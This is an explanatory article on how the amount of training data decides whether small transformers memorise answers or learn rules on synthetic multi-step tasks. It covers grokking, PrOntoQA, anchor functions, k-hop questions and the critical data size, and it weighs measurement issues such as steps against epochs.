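# How the amount of training data decides whether transformers memorise or apply rules on synthetic multi-step reasoning tasks

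## What does it mean to memorise a multi-step task, and what does it mean to apply its rules?

Transformers are the neural networks behind current language models. When a transformer is trained on questions with several steps, such as adding five to a number and then adding one more, it can store the answer to each training question, or it can learn the steps, which also lets it answer questions that weren't in its training data. Researchers study this difference mostly by training small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks and varying, among other things, the number of distinct training examples. The networks tend to store answers when they have few examples and to learn the steps when they have more. How firmly this pattern holds depends on how storing an answer and applying a rule are defined, and some solutions fall in between and fit neither description well.

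### How a transformer fits its training examples

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, which are units such as words, parts of words or single numbers. It turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector), adds a second vector that marks the token's position, and passes the result through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, followed by a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. In the attention block, each position computes a query, a key and a value from its vector, compares its query with the keys of the positions up to and including itself, and takes in a weighted average of the values at those positions. The result is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax turns the comparison scores into positive weights that sum to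 one. After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is its answer. A network that must answer immediately has to carry out all the steps of a task within these layers, because it cannot write down an intermediate result and read it back.

A network's weights are its adjustable numbers, and they start out random. At each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and an algorithm measures how little probability it gave to the right answers and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained on 900,000 sequences in batches of 2,048 for 210 epochs, or about 440 steps per epoch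 and 92,000 steps in all. Training set size is the number of distinct examples, here 900,000, regardless of how many times each is shown. Convergence time is the number of steps or epochs until the network fits the training examples to a stated threshold. Papers use different units and thresholds, so their figures can rarely be compared directly.

Two settings, initialisation scale and weight decay, matter throughout the research. Initialisation scale is how large the random starting weights are. Zhang and colleagues set it through an exponent γ, so a larger γ means smaller starting weights, but *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) multiplies by γ, so a larger γ means larger ones. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training, so large weights survive only where they keep reducing the error. Its strength is set by a coefficient, usually written λ. One common form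 adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the quantity that training minimises.

Perfect accuracy on the training examples does not show whether a network has memorised them or learned the rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer to fill in the missing entries of operation tables, such as division modulo 97 (arithmetic in which numbers wrap round at 97, as hours do at 12). The network had about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the tokens, and half of the division table is fewer than 5,000 equations, so it could probably have stored them all. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network fitted its training equations but did not learn to answer new ones within the allotted steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. Power and colleagues write that to such a model "the data is effectively random". On division, training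 accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on unseen equations took close to 1,000,000 steps to reach the same level. For most of that run, an observer could not have used training accuracy to tell whether the network would eventually generalise, as it did on division, or fail to, as it did on the other operation.

In grokking, a network fits its training set first and becomes accurate on new examples only much later. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, so it is not limited to arithmetic tables.

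### Three artificial tasks

PrOntoQA generates questions about chains of categories. Saparov and He (2022) built it in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* to examine how large language models reason. For example, given that every cat is a carnivore, that no carnivore is herbivorous and that Fae is a cat, is it true or false that Fae is not herbivorous? Answering takes two applications of modus ponens, the rule of logic that leads from "all f are g" and "this is an f" to "this is a g". For each question, the program generates a hierarchy of three to ten categories, by default with nonsense names such as "wumpus", and adds distractor sentences so that the wording does not give away the answer. Each question contains all the facts needed to answer it, and these facts change between questions, so remembering a fact about wumpuses from one question does not help with later ones. Guessing true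 or false scores 50%, and a network that has only stored its training questions should do about that well on new ones. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used this task in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions by Reasoning*, for an experiment in which training first slowed down and then sped up as the amount of data increased.

Answering a k-hop question means chaining k facts that the question does not state, so the network must have learned them in training. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) invented a population of people and the relations between them, and trained networks on both the individual facts and the k-hop questions. Suppose Jennifer's instructor is Robert, and Robert's teacher is Anna. "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" is then a two-hop question with the answer Anna.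 Robert is the bridge entity, an intermediate answer that the question does not name and that the network has to find without writing it down.

This task shows that a network that applies rules still has to memorise facts. In the larger of their two data sets, Yao and colleagues have 500 people in five tiers of 100, with 20 relations leading from each person to people in the next tier up. That allows 20 × 20 × 100 = 40,000 two-hop questions about the bottom tier. A network could store all 40,000 answers, or it could store the 4,000 facts behind them (20 for each person in the two lowest tiers) and answer each question by looking up two facts in turn. Only the second method lets the network use its stored facts to answer a new question.

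*Anchor function* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the third family, anchor functions. The name refers to phrases like "summation of 1, 16, 17", where one word, the anchor, determines what to do with the rest. In the simplest version, the only anchor is the number 3, and the answer is the number that immediately follows it in the sequence. The version that matters here has two anchors, each standing for an operation, and the network must apply the two operations in turn.

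Researchers use synthetic tasks mainly because ordinary text hides which rule generates the right answers and which examples the network has already seen. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that can name Tom Cruise's mother but cannot say who her son is. The model may be unable to reverse a fact, or the question about the mother may be far more common in its training text, and it is hard to check which. Saparov and He observed a related effect directly. A large pretrained model did much better when the categories in their questions were real and the statements true than when the categories were invented. With the real categories, it also did not get worse as the chains grew from three steps to five, since it could skip steps whose outcome it had already learned. With artificial data, the experimenter writes the rule and keeps the full list of what the network saw. Zhang and colleagues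 compare anchor functions to mice in diabetes research. The comparison fits both the strengths and the limits of synthetic tasks, since mice are cheap and easy to control, but results from them do not always carry over.

### Counting what each solution stores

In their 2025 experiments, Zhang and colleagues use four operations: a adds 5, b adds 1, c subtracts 2 and d subtracts 8. Each nine-token input consists of a starting number, two operations directly after it, and six irrelevant numbers in the remaining places. In the sequence 23, a, b, 43, 46, 74, 54, 44, 72, operation a turns 23 into 28 and operation b turns 28 into the answer, 29. If g(x; a) is the result of applying a to x, the target is g(g(x; a); b). *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) illustrates the same task with a row of numbered people, in which someone starts at person 23, moves five places to the right and then one more, and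 finds the answer there.

There are 81 possible starting numbers, from 20 to 100, and 16 ordered pairs of the four operations. A network could get the training examples right in any of the following ways.

The crudest way to memorise the task is to store each training sequence whole, including the irrelevant numbers. This takes 900,000 items and doesn't help with any other sequence. A network that has learned which three tokens matter needs only a lookup table of 81 × 16 = 1,296 entries. The table stores "23, a, b gives 29" and "24, a, b gives 30" as separate, unrelated entries. Both solutions count as memorising because they store only the answers to particular inputs.

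In pair-level memorisation, the network learns "a then b" as a single operation that adds 6. This works for every starting number, including ones it has not seen with that pair, but the network does not learn that a alone adds 5. Learning each pair as a unit takes 16 mappings, or 10 if the network ignores order. It can ignore order because additions and subtractions give the same total either way round, as *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) points out for the same four operations. The ten are the four doubled operations (a then a, and so on) and the six mixed pairs.

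A rule-based solution needs only four mappings, one for each operation, and a way to apply one after another. No training sequence shows an operation by itself, so the network has to infer the four mappings from pairs of operations. The pairs provide enough information to do this. For example, applying a twice adds 10, so a adds 5.

Zhang and colleagues described much the same progression in their 2024 paper, from four single mappings, through ten pair mappings, to the output of every individual data point. It is more informative to treat this as a series of levels than to classify a model as either memorising or reasoning, because a model can do both. For example, a model that has learned that "a then b" adds 6 has generalised over numbers but memorised over pairs.

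These counts make the more rule-based solutions look somewhat more compact than they are, because the units differ. An entry in the lookup table is one answer, while a mapping covers all 81 starting numbers, and "add 6" is compact only because numbers come in an order that a network can exploit. Ali uses a version without such an order. It has eight operations, each a random reshuffling of 16 symbols, so in effect the shortest description of an operation is the list of its 16 results. A rule-based solution then stores 8 × 16 = 128 entries, against 64 × 16 = 1,024 for the full lookup table. It still needs fewer entries, but by a factor of eight rather than several hundred. For most such reshufflings, the order of the operations also matters, so the intermediate solution that ignores it no longer works.

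How much of a network's capacity a lookup table uses depends on the size of both. Capacity is the number of bits of arbitrary information that a network can store. Researchers estimate it by training the network on random labels, where there is no rule to find. If the 1,296 answers were arbitrary whole numbers from 4 to 110, the lowest and highest results that the four operations allow, the table would take up about 8,700 bits.

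### Which test separates which solution

To find out what a network has memorised and whether it applies the rules, researchers hold some examples back from training. An in-distribution test uses new examples built from pairs of operations that occurred in training. An out-of-distribution test uses pairs that never occurred, although each operation in them did. Zhang and colleagues trained on 14 of the 16 pairs and held back "c then d" and "d then c". Starting from 23, "c then d" should give 21 and then 13. A network that has memorised pairs has learned 14 mappings, or nine if it ignores order, and none of them covers "c then d".

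| Solution | What the network stores | How many | New example of a trained pair | Pair absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising, whole sequences | Every training sequence | 900,000 | Fails | Fails |
| Memorising, lookup table | One answer per starting number and pair | 1,296 for all 16 pairs | Depends on the split | Fails |
| Pair-level, order kept | One mapping per ordered pair | 16 | Passes | Fails |
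| Pair-level, order ignored | One mapping per unordered pair | 10 | Passes | Fails |
| Rule-based | One mapping per operation | 4 | Passes | Passes |

The entry reads "depends on the split" because in-distribution tests differ in what they hold out of training. A strict test would leave out every case of, say, 23 followed by a and b, so that only a network that had learned the pair as a unit could answer it. *Anchor function* proposes a similar split, in which each anchor has its own permitted set of starting numbers in training and the test uses the others. The 2025 experiments use a weaker test. A starting number can appear in seven positions in the nine-token sequence, and Zhang and colleagues exclude each number from one of those positions in training, then test it there. The training set therefore still contains 23 followed by a and b elsewhere in the sequence, and a lookup table that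 ignored position would pass. Failure is evidence that the network has stored whole sequences or tied its answers to positions. But "good in-distribution generalisation" overstates what a pass shows, because other evidence is needed to distinguish a lookup table from a set of pair mappings. Ali's version has no in-distribution test, because the training set contains every symbol with every trained pair.

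For k-hop questions, the same kind of test gives stronger evidence. Yao and colleagues train on half of the possible two-hop questions in their larger data set and test on questions from the other half. Nearly every combination of relations, such as "teacher of the instructor", will appear in training with some people, so this is an in-distribution test by the definition above. But because the facts are random, knowing the answer to "who is the teacher of the instructor?" for fifty people gives no hint about the fifty-first. Pair-level memorisation therefore works no better here than memorising a list of answers. A network that does well on the held-out questions has very probably chained the facts.

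Wrong answers can be as useful as right ones for working out how a network solves the task. Both forms of pair-level memorisation fail on "c then d", but a network that ignores order should give the same answer to "c then d" and "d then c", whether or not it is correct. Zhang and colleagues check for this. In a neater design from 2024, they trained the network on a false result for "c then d", subtracting 6 where the rules subtract 10, and held back only "d then c". Given 23 and "d then c", a network that ignores order answers 17, while one that applies the two operations answers 13.

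Papers use the term "out of distribution" differently. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) uses transformations of short strings, such as shifting every letter (APPL becomes NCCY) or moving the first letter to the end (NCCY becomes CCYN), and grades its tests in four levels. New combinations of trained transformations have their own level, "compositional", and a test is "out of distribution" only if none of its transformations occurred in training. Much of what the anchor-function papers call out-of-distribution would fall into a milder level on this scale, so a failure "out of distribution" in one paper may not contradict a success in another.

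Passing a test on new combinations doesn't prove that a model applies the rules. Two held-out pairs out of 16 is a small sample, and researchers often don't measure how close unseen combinations are to the training data. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that many positive results for models that give only the final answer may be artefacts of how the benchmark was built. On true-or-false tasks like PrOntoQA, a model can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason, so Saparov and He checked each step of the written reasoning as well as the final answer. Summarising earlier work on grokking, Yao and colleagues note that a memorising solution and a general one can both be present in the same network during training, so 60% accuracy on new combinations may reflect a mixture of the two rather than a half-learned rule.

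## What happens to training speed and test accuracy as the training set grows?

Adding examples should lengthen training if a network stores them one by one, but if it learns a rule that covers them all, they should add little training time and might even help. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, trained transformers on different amounts of data from PrOntoQA, the true-or-false questions about chains of invented categories. They recorded how many steps each network took to fit its examples and how accurate it was on new ones. As the data grew, training in one of their two configurations first slowed down and then sped up, and accuracy on new questions rose with the speed-up.

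### Two configurations and their curves

The networks had the architecture of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and learned by predicting each next token in the training examples. In the test, Zhang and colleagues scored only the network's judgement of whether the relation between the categories held, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

The starting weights of each layer came from a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs to the layer. The first configuration combined γ = 0.5 with a weight decay coefficient of 0.01, and the second combined γ = 0.7 with a coefficient of 0.1. For a layer with 768 inputs, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the standard deviation is about 0.036 in the first configuration and about 0.0096 in the second. The first therefore starts with weights nearly four times as large at that width and penalises large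 weights a tenth as strongly.

With large starting weights and weak weight decay, a network trained on a small set had poor accuracy on new questions. As the set grew, the network needed more steps to fit it, and accuracy stayed poor. Past a certain size, the network needed fewer steps than before, even though it had more examples to fit, and its test accuracy rose. With small starting weights and stronger weight decay, the network fitted a training set of the same size faster and generalised better.

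In the 2025 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues mislabel the configuration with γ = 0.5 as a small initialisation in the caption for these curves. That exponent gives the larger weights, and the main text of both versions describes them as large. A more serious limitation is that the 2024 paper has error bars for one of its anchor-function experiments and none for PrOntoQA, so it is hard to know how much the shape of the curve would change with a new set of random starting weights.

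### The explanation

Zhang and colleagues interpret the first curve as a change of strategy. The network can easily store a small training set, so it memorises the answers, which don't help it with new questions. Each added example gives it more to memorise, so fitting takes longer while test accuracy remains poor. Eventually the network, "constrained by its complexity", can no longer memorise all the data and starts to fit it by reasoning, which makes training faster and improves accuracy on new questions. Zhang (2024), in *Initialization Is Critical to Reasoning Ability of Transformer*, summarises this for a conference talk as "More data, more steps to memorize", followed by "Memorization to inference".

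On this account, a network with small starting weights begins simple and becomes only as complex as the data require. The second configuration therefore tends towards the rule from the start and does not need to switch to it.

The speed-up is the main evidence in this argument. Accuracy on new examples improves with more data in nearly every kind of machine learning, and a larger training set would be expected to take longer to fit. But a network that stored every example separately should not finish sooner on a larger set, because it would have more to store. Past the turning point, then, learning some examples very probably helps the network with others, and it can only do so through something the examples have in common.

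Why the network stops memorising is much less clear. It may run out of capacity, or it may still have room but learn the rule before it finishes memorising, perhaps because a larger and more varied training set makes the rule easier to learn. Either explanation would produce a curve that rises and then falls.

### Steps against epochs

Zhang and colleagues measure convergence time in steps. With a fixed batch size, each pass through a larger training set takes more steps, which makes the slow half of the curve harder to interpret. Training for E epochs on N examples with batch size B takes E × N / B steps. The table uses made-up figures and batches of 100 examples.

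| Training examples | Steps in one epoch | Epochs until fitted | Steps until fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 20 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 200,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 |

Suppose a hypothetical network needs to see each example twenty times, whether it trains on 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The larger set takes ten times as many steps, even though no single example is harder to fit. Suppose the number of steps then halves when the set grows from 100,000 to 200,000 examples. Each epoch is now twice as long, so the number of epochs falls by a factor of four. Longer epochs can make training look slower in steps but not faster, so any speed-up in steps is even larger in epochs.

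Counting in epochs has the opposite fault, because a network that needs the same number of steps however many examples it has will seem to learn faster on a larger training set. The imaginary network takes 10,000 steps with either 50,000 or 200,000 examples, but with the larger set it takes a quarter as many epochs. The slow-then-fast pattern would be most convincing if the slowdown appeared in epochs and the speed-up in steps. The PrOntoQA curve shows the speed-up in steps, but its slowdown is also measured in steps and could come partly or wholly from longer epochs.

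Steps are a sensible unit for measuring the slowdown if the claim is only that memorising more examples takes more work in total. A network that needs a constant number of exposures per example will take steps in proportion to the size of the training set. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) finds that in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise, the training time before memorisation sets in grows linearly with the size of the data set. But the explanation of the PrOntoQA curve depends on storing the examples becoming too hard, and a constant number of exposures per example would not show this. The number of epochs should go up as well.

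Training on a larger set can take more epochs, as well as making each epoch longer. In *Capacity Matters* (2025), where transformers had to store rows of real-world data, networks with smaller sets learned most of what they would learn in five or six epochs and levelled off by epoch 20. Networks with larger sets improved little in the first 15 epochs, and beyond about 70,000 rows they needed many more epochs to memorise the data. The networks ended up storing about 46,800 of 50,000 rows, 63,800 of 70,000 and 86,800 of 100,000, so the stored share fell from 94% to 87%. Because the task is different, this result makes the slowdown on PrOntoQA plausible without confirming it.

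Some slowdowns, measured in steps, come from how training is scheduled or how convergence is recorded rather than from memorising. In their main anchor-function runs, Zhang and colleagues gradually raise the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, over the first ten epochs. With 900,000 examples and batches of 2,048, ten epochs last about 4,400 steps. With 100,000 examples they would last about 490. If the PrOntoQA runs also tied their schedule to epochs, the networks with more data spent more steps making small adjustments, which alone could delay convergence. Convergence can also appear later if a program checks for it only at the end of each epoch, because the recorded time then can't be shorter than one epoch.

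Test accuracy is also hard to compare when every network trains for the same number of epochs, because networks with larger training sets get more training steps. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) fine-tunes the language model Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000, 30,000 and 100,000 examples from a set of mathematics problems. Smaller learning rates sufficed on the larger sets, which the paper attributes to the extra steps. As grokking shows, extra steps can raise accuracy on new examples even when the training set stays the same. To attribute a rise in PrOntoQA accuracy to the number of distinct examples, an experimenter would have to give every network the same number of steps, or train each one until its test accuracy stopped changing.

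### Thresholds

The measured effect of training set size on training speed can depend as much on the threshold for convergence as on the unit of training time. In a separate anchor-function experiment in the 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues write of "training steps" but count epochs. Their text sets the threshold at a training loss of 0.05, while the caption sets it at 100% training accuracy. Loss is the error that training reduces, and 0.05 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.95 for the right answer. A network can reach that loss with 1% of its examples still wrong, for example by giving the right answer a probability of 0.99 in 99 cases out of 100 and 0.02 in the other. It reaches 100% accuracy only when it gets every example right, and a larger training set is more likely to contain an example that takes very long to learn.

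*Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) makes both choices explicit by counting how many times a language model has to see each training example before it has memorised a given share of them. Models of every size memorised any share below 40% within the first few epochs, but the smaller models took unreasonably long to memorise more than 95%. A comparison across training set sizes could therefore easily show a steep slowdown at one memorisation threshold and hardly any at another.

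### Reading a strategy off a curve

Zhang and colleagues inferred memorising and reasoning in the PrOntoQA networks from the curves, whereas they examined the inside of their anchor-function networks. The inference has some support, because the 2025 paper includes a direct test of whether convergence time depends on strategy.

For that test, Zhang and colleagues trained networks on 100,000 anchor-function sequences and replaced the correct results for some pairs of operations with results that break the rule. They always changed both orders of a pair together, so "a then b" and "b then a" still gave the same answer. A network that learns each pair as a unit should hardly be affected, since a wrong result is no harder to store than a right one. A network that learns the single operations should train more slowly, because it also has to learn the exceptions. As expected, over nine runs per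 setting, networks with γ = 0.5 took roughly the same number of epochs however many pairs broke the rule, while networks with γ = 0.8 took longer as the number of exceptions grew. The mix-up of steps and epochs doesn't affect this comparison, because the training set size is fixed and so the two units differ only by a constant factor.

So convergence time can help indicate whether a model is memorising or applying rules. On PrOntoQA, however, the researchers varied the number of examples rather than how well the examples fit a rule, and varying the number changes many more things at once.

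Test accuracy is a partial guide to how a network reaches its answers. If a network worked out a share p of the answers and guessed the rest with even odds, it would score p + (1 − p)/2, so a score of 75% would correspond to working out half of them. But a high score isn't enough to identify the method. In the COGS task, a network turns English sentences into a formal representation of their meaning. With 20,000 training examples, both of Zhang and colleagues' configurations scored over 99% on the in-distribution test but still differed considerably on the out-of-distribution test. The rise on PrOntoQA could likewise reflect a method that works on questions like those in training and fails on less familiar ones.

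Another weakness of the comparison between the two configurations is that starting weights and weight decay changed together. The second configuration's faster convergence and better accuracy could come from either change alone or from the two together. Two more sets of runs, γ = 0.5 with a weight decay coefficient of 0.1 and γ = 0.7 with 0.01, would separate their effects. Starting weights probably contribute, since *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization* (Yao, Zhang and Xu, 2025) also found that smaller starting weights favour reasoning tasks and larger ones favour memorisation. The problem doesn't affect the slow-then-fast curve, because both settings stay fixed along it.

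### The same pattern on another task

If training on another multi-step task first takes more steps and then fewer as the training set grows, that would be good evidence that the network uses something its examples share beyond the turning point. It would not show that the network has learned the intended rule. On the two-operation task, a network that moved from a lookup table to pair-level memorisation might well train faster and do better on new examples of familiar pairs without having learned the single operations.

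The evidence that a network applies rules would be much stronger if the network converged before it had gone through its training set once. With 900,000 examples in batches of 2,048, a network that reaches the threshold at step 300 has seen about 614,000 of them. The other 286,000 can then partly serve as a test set. If the network also answers those correctly, it can't have memorised the answers, provided that the examples don't repeat, in another form, questions it has already seen.

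A curve without the slow part is ambiguous, because the experimenter may have started with training sets already past the turning point, or used a configuration that leads to the rule even on small sets. On k-hop questions, for instance, Yao, Du and colleagues report that networks converge faster with more data. A curve that only slows down is just as ambiguous, because the turning point may lie beyond the largest set tried. There is also no reason to expect the turning point at the same number of examples on a different task or in a different network.

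Such curves would be easier to interpret with a simple control, in which the same network trains on the same questions but with the true and false labels shuffled. Shuffling leaves no rule connecting the questions to the labels, so the time the network needs to fit them shows how long memorisation takes at each training set size, with the same batch size, schedule and threshold. If the network fits the real labels no faster than the shuffled ones on small sets but clearly faster on large ones, longer epochs can't explain the difference, since they affect both curves equally.

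## Is there a critical amount of training data?

The PrOntoQA curve turns at some training set size, which suggests a threshold below which networks memorise and above which they apply the rule. Grokking research has a similar concept, the critical data size, which is the training set size below which a network in a given set-up never generalises. It may not match the turning point on PrOntoQA, because that curve tracks how long a network takes to fit its training examples, whereas the critical data size concerns its answers to new ones. The grokking experiments are still useful for finding thresholds, since they include hundreds of runs on tasks with a known rule. They show a threshold, but its position depends on how long the network trains and on its initial weights.

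### Less data, longer delay

The idea of a critical amount of training data comes from the operation tables in which Power and colleagues discovered grokking. Most of these tasks take one step. Some formulas, such as x² + xy + y², take several steps on paper, but every equation in a table uses the same formula, so the network never has to combine familiar operations in a new order. The experiments therefore show when a network learns to fill the gaps in a table, which is an in-distribution test, but not whether it would handle new combinations.

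Power and colleagues used a table built from the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Each of its 14,400 entries gives the result of doing one rearrangement after another, and the network receives each rearrangement as an unrelated symbol. They trained networks on different shares of the table, seven times for each share, and recorded the median number of steps to reach 99% accuracy on the remaining entries. Over a range of training set sizes, the networks still ended at 100%, but they took far longer with less data. When the training set was around 25–30% of the table, removing one more percentage point increased the median number of steps by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% would make training take between five and eight times as many steps. The number of steps needed to fit the training examples changed much less, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 and tending to fall as the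 training set shrank.

A delay that grows this fast can look like a threshold when training stops after a fixed number of steps. Power and colleagues gave these runs 500,000 steps and most of their others 100,000. If the delay kept growing by 40–50% with each percentage point of data removed, ten times as many steps would let a network manage with roughly six or seven points less data. The smallest training set that works therefore depends partly on how long the network is trained.

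The critical amount also depends on the operation and the training method. Operations that give the same answer in either order, such as addition, tended to need less data than similar operations where order matters, such as subtraction. Weight decay had a very large effect, more than halving the number of examples needed on the table of rearrangements compared with most of the other training methods that Power and colleagues tried.

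### Why the two costs should cross

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, gave a reason to expect a real threshold, one that longer training would not remove. They use "circuit" for a mechanism inside the network that turns an input into scores for the possible answers. Their argument has five premises:

1. A network can fit its training set with a memorising circuit or with a rule circuit, and only the rule circuit does well on new examples.
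2. Even when every training answer is right, the network can reduce its error further by giving the right answers higher scores. Higher scores take larger weights, and weight decay penalises those.
3. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same scores with smaller weights. Given enough training, the more efficient circuit ends up stronger.
4. A memorising circuit gets nearly every additional example wrong until it stores it, so each one costs more weight. A rule circuit already gives the right answer, so its cost stays the same.
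5. With a tiny training set, say fewer than five examples, memorising is cheaper.

Suppose that, with D training examples, a memorising circuit needs weights of total size P_mem(D) to reach a given score, and a rule circuit needs P_gen. P_mem(D) starts below P_gen and rises with D, while P_gen is constant, so the two should be equal at some dataset size D_crit. Weight decay favours memorising below D_crit and the rule above it. The network may still have plenty of room to store the answers above D_crit, but storing them takes larger weights than applying the rule.

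The argument also predicts that changing the weight decay coefficient will not move the crossing point, as long as there is some weight decay, because the coefficient multiplies the penalty on both circuits. Changing it should only affect how quickly the network gets to the circuit with the smaller penalty. The crossing does not explain the delay in grokking, so Varma and colleagues also assume that the network learns the rule circuit more slowly.

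The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which the researchers tested directly. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, whose full table has 12,769 equations. They replaced the answers with random ones to get networks that only memorise. To get networks that only apply the rule, they trained on large shares of the table and checked that more than 95% of the magnitude of the networks' outputs fitted the pattern produced by the known rule for modular addition. As the training set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores, while the weights needed by the rule networks did not change.

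Efficiency varied a great deal between random starts, however, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some rule networks. If both efficiencies depend on the random start, so does the amount of data at which the rule becomes more efficient. A small task may also have too few possible examples for memorising to become less efficient than applying the rule. That could be why Power and colleagues' networks never learned x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 from 95% of its equations, although the step limit could equally be the reason.

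The argument doesn't cover training without weight decay, where grokking also happens. The network that took close to a million steps to generalise on division was trained without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent is itself biased towards rule circuits in a similar way, and they accept that their explanation is incomplete.

### Losing the rule again

If the costs cross, a network that has already learned the rule should lose it if it continues training on too few examples. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect and named it ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table until they answered everything correctly, then continued training on only part of it, using seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 equations and ten runs for each. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the rest of the table became poor again, while training accuracy stayed perfect. As the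 subsets got smaller, accuracy on the rest of the table fell sharply from strong to almost none, at the same subset size whatever the strength of weight decay. Weight decay also made no difference to where accuracy fell on most of the other modular-arithmetic and permutation tables they tried.

This is the best evidence for the efficiency argument. The networks had already learned the rule, and it was correct for every example they still saw, so a lack of information in the small training set can't explain why they lost it. The argument predicts this loss if storing a few hundred answers takes smaller weights than applying the rule.

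Varma and colleagues also looked for semi-grokking, in which a network memorises first and later improves only part of the way. Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and training might settle on a mixture. They trained 200 networks from random weights on between 1,500 and 2,050 equations, slightly above their estimate of the critical size. At least six clearly ended with middling accuracy, one of them at 83%. That is only a few of the 200, and under the theory, training could also have settled on one circuit or the other.

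Many more runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs and then generalised fully. One network trained on 1,532 equations (12% of the table) reached about 55% accuracy after 8 million epochs, stayed there for another 10 million, then rose to 100%. If training had stopped at 15 million epochs, the run would have been recorded as a partial failure. Varma and colleagues guess that many of their other partial and complete failures would also have improved with more time.

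The critical size also depends on whether the network has already learned the rule. One network trained from random weights reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 training equations. Networks that had already learned the rule and then lost part of it ended at about 70% with 800 to 1,000. If the critical size depended only on how efficient the two solutions are, both groups should have reached that accuracy with about the same number of equations. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size "an oversimplified concept", because the random initial weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

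They also found that, on the small subsets, networks that started with the rule always finished with a lower training loss than networks that started with random weights. The second group had therefore missed a better solution for the same examples, which helps explain the gap. A network that fails to learn the rule from scratch may have so little data that memorising is the better solution, or it may have enough data for the rule to be better but be unable to find it. Retraining a network that has already learned the rule comes much closer to measuring the amount of data at which the rule becomes better.

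This also explains why two findings about weight decay don't conflict. Power and colleagues, mostly comparing weight decay with none, found that it greatly reduced the number of examples a network needs to find the rule within a fixed number of steps. Varma and colleagues always used some weight decay and found that its strength didn't change the number of examples a network needs to keep the rule. Stronger decay can speed up the search for the rule without changing which solution is more efficient.

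### Critical sizes on text

Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, extended the idea from operation tables to ordinary language. They define the critical data size as the smallest number of training examples with which a model's expected test accuracy reaches a chosen level ε. They expect the model to only memorise well below that size, to show grokking around it, and to memorise and generalise at about the same time well above it.

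Varma and colleagues' critical size is the point where memorising and generalising are equally efficient, and such a point may not exist. With the definition above, a critical size exists whenever accuracy improves with data, because some smallest number of examples will reach any attainable ε, however smooth the curve. Its existence is therefore no evidence of a sudden change of strategy, and any such evidence has to come from the shape of the curve.

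Zhu and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on random subsets of four data sets and recorded how many steps each took to fit its training examples and how many it took to do well on new ones. They put the critical size where the second number peaks, which is where a model only just generalises. The peak is distinct on addition modulo 113. Models with 1,000 or 1,500 training equations did not reach 50% accuracy on new ones. Near the critical size, at around 2,000, models fitted their examples within 500 steps but needed about 3,500 to generalise. With much more data, they generalised in about 500. The time to fit the training examples hardly changed with the size of the set, so there is no sign on this task of the slowdown that the PrOntoQA networks showed.

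The other data sets were IMDB film reviews and Yelp reviews, which the model had to label as positive or negative, and a question-answering task from a collection of written instructions. To make grokking visible on the reviews, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the starting weights by ten and used weak weight decay (a coefficient of 0.01). On IMDB, a one-layer model fitted its training reviews early, stayed at chance on new ones for about 350,000 steps, and jumped to about 87%. As the training set grew, however, accuracy rose gradually from about 67% to about 80%. Cutting the Yelp training set from about 350,000 reviews to a tenth of that lowered accuracy by only about five points. On the instruction task, generalisation also changed from slow to fast, but training accuracy fluctuated more.

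A threshold is hard to see in the review data. Zhu and colleagues describe the transition as smoother and suggest that larger data sets and messier tasks are responsible. A more basic difference is that sentiment has no single rule that a model either has or lacks. A model can learn from a few reviews that "dull" is a bad sign, and learn to recognise sarcasm from many thousands. The efficiency argument applies only if there are two separate groups of circuits with nothing in between, which Varma and colleagues say is specific to algorithmic tasks.

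Zhu and colleagues also varied model size on IMDB, using two to six layers and hidden widths from 16 to 256 units. Larger models needed a larger share of the data to reach 80% accuracy. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports the opposite for modular addition, where wider one-layer transformers generalised from fewer examples. The difference may come from the task, but it may also come from Zhu and colleagues multiplying every starting weight by ten. They approximate that the time to generalise grows with the logarithm of the weights' starting size divided by their final size. A wider model with these inflated weights has more to shrink, so if it fails to generalise within a fixed number of steps, it could appear to need more data. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat the effect of model size as a competition between the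 time to memorise and the time to generalise.

### What doubling the data does

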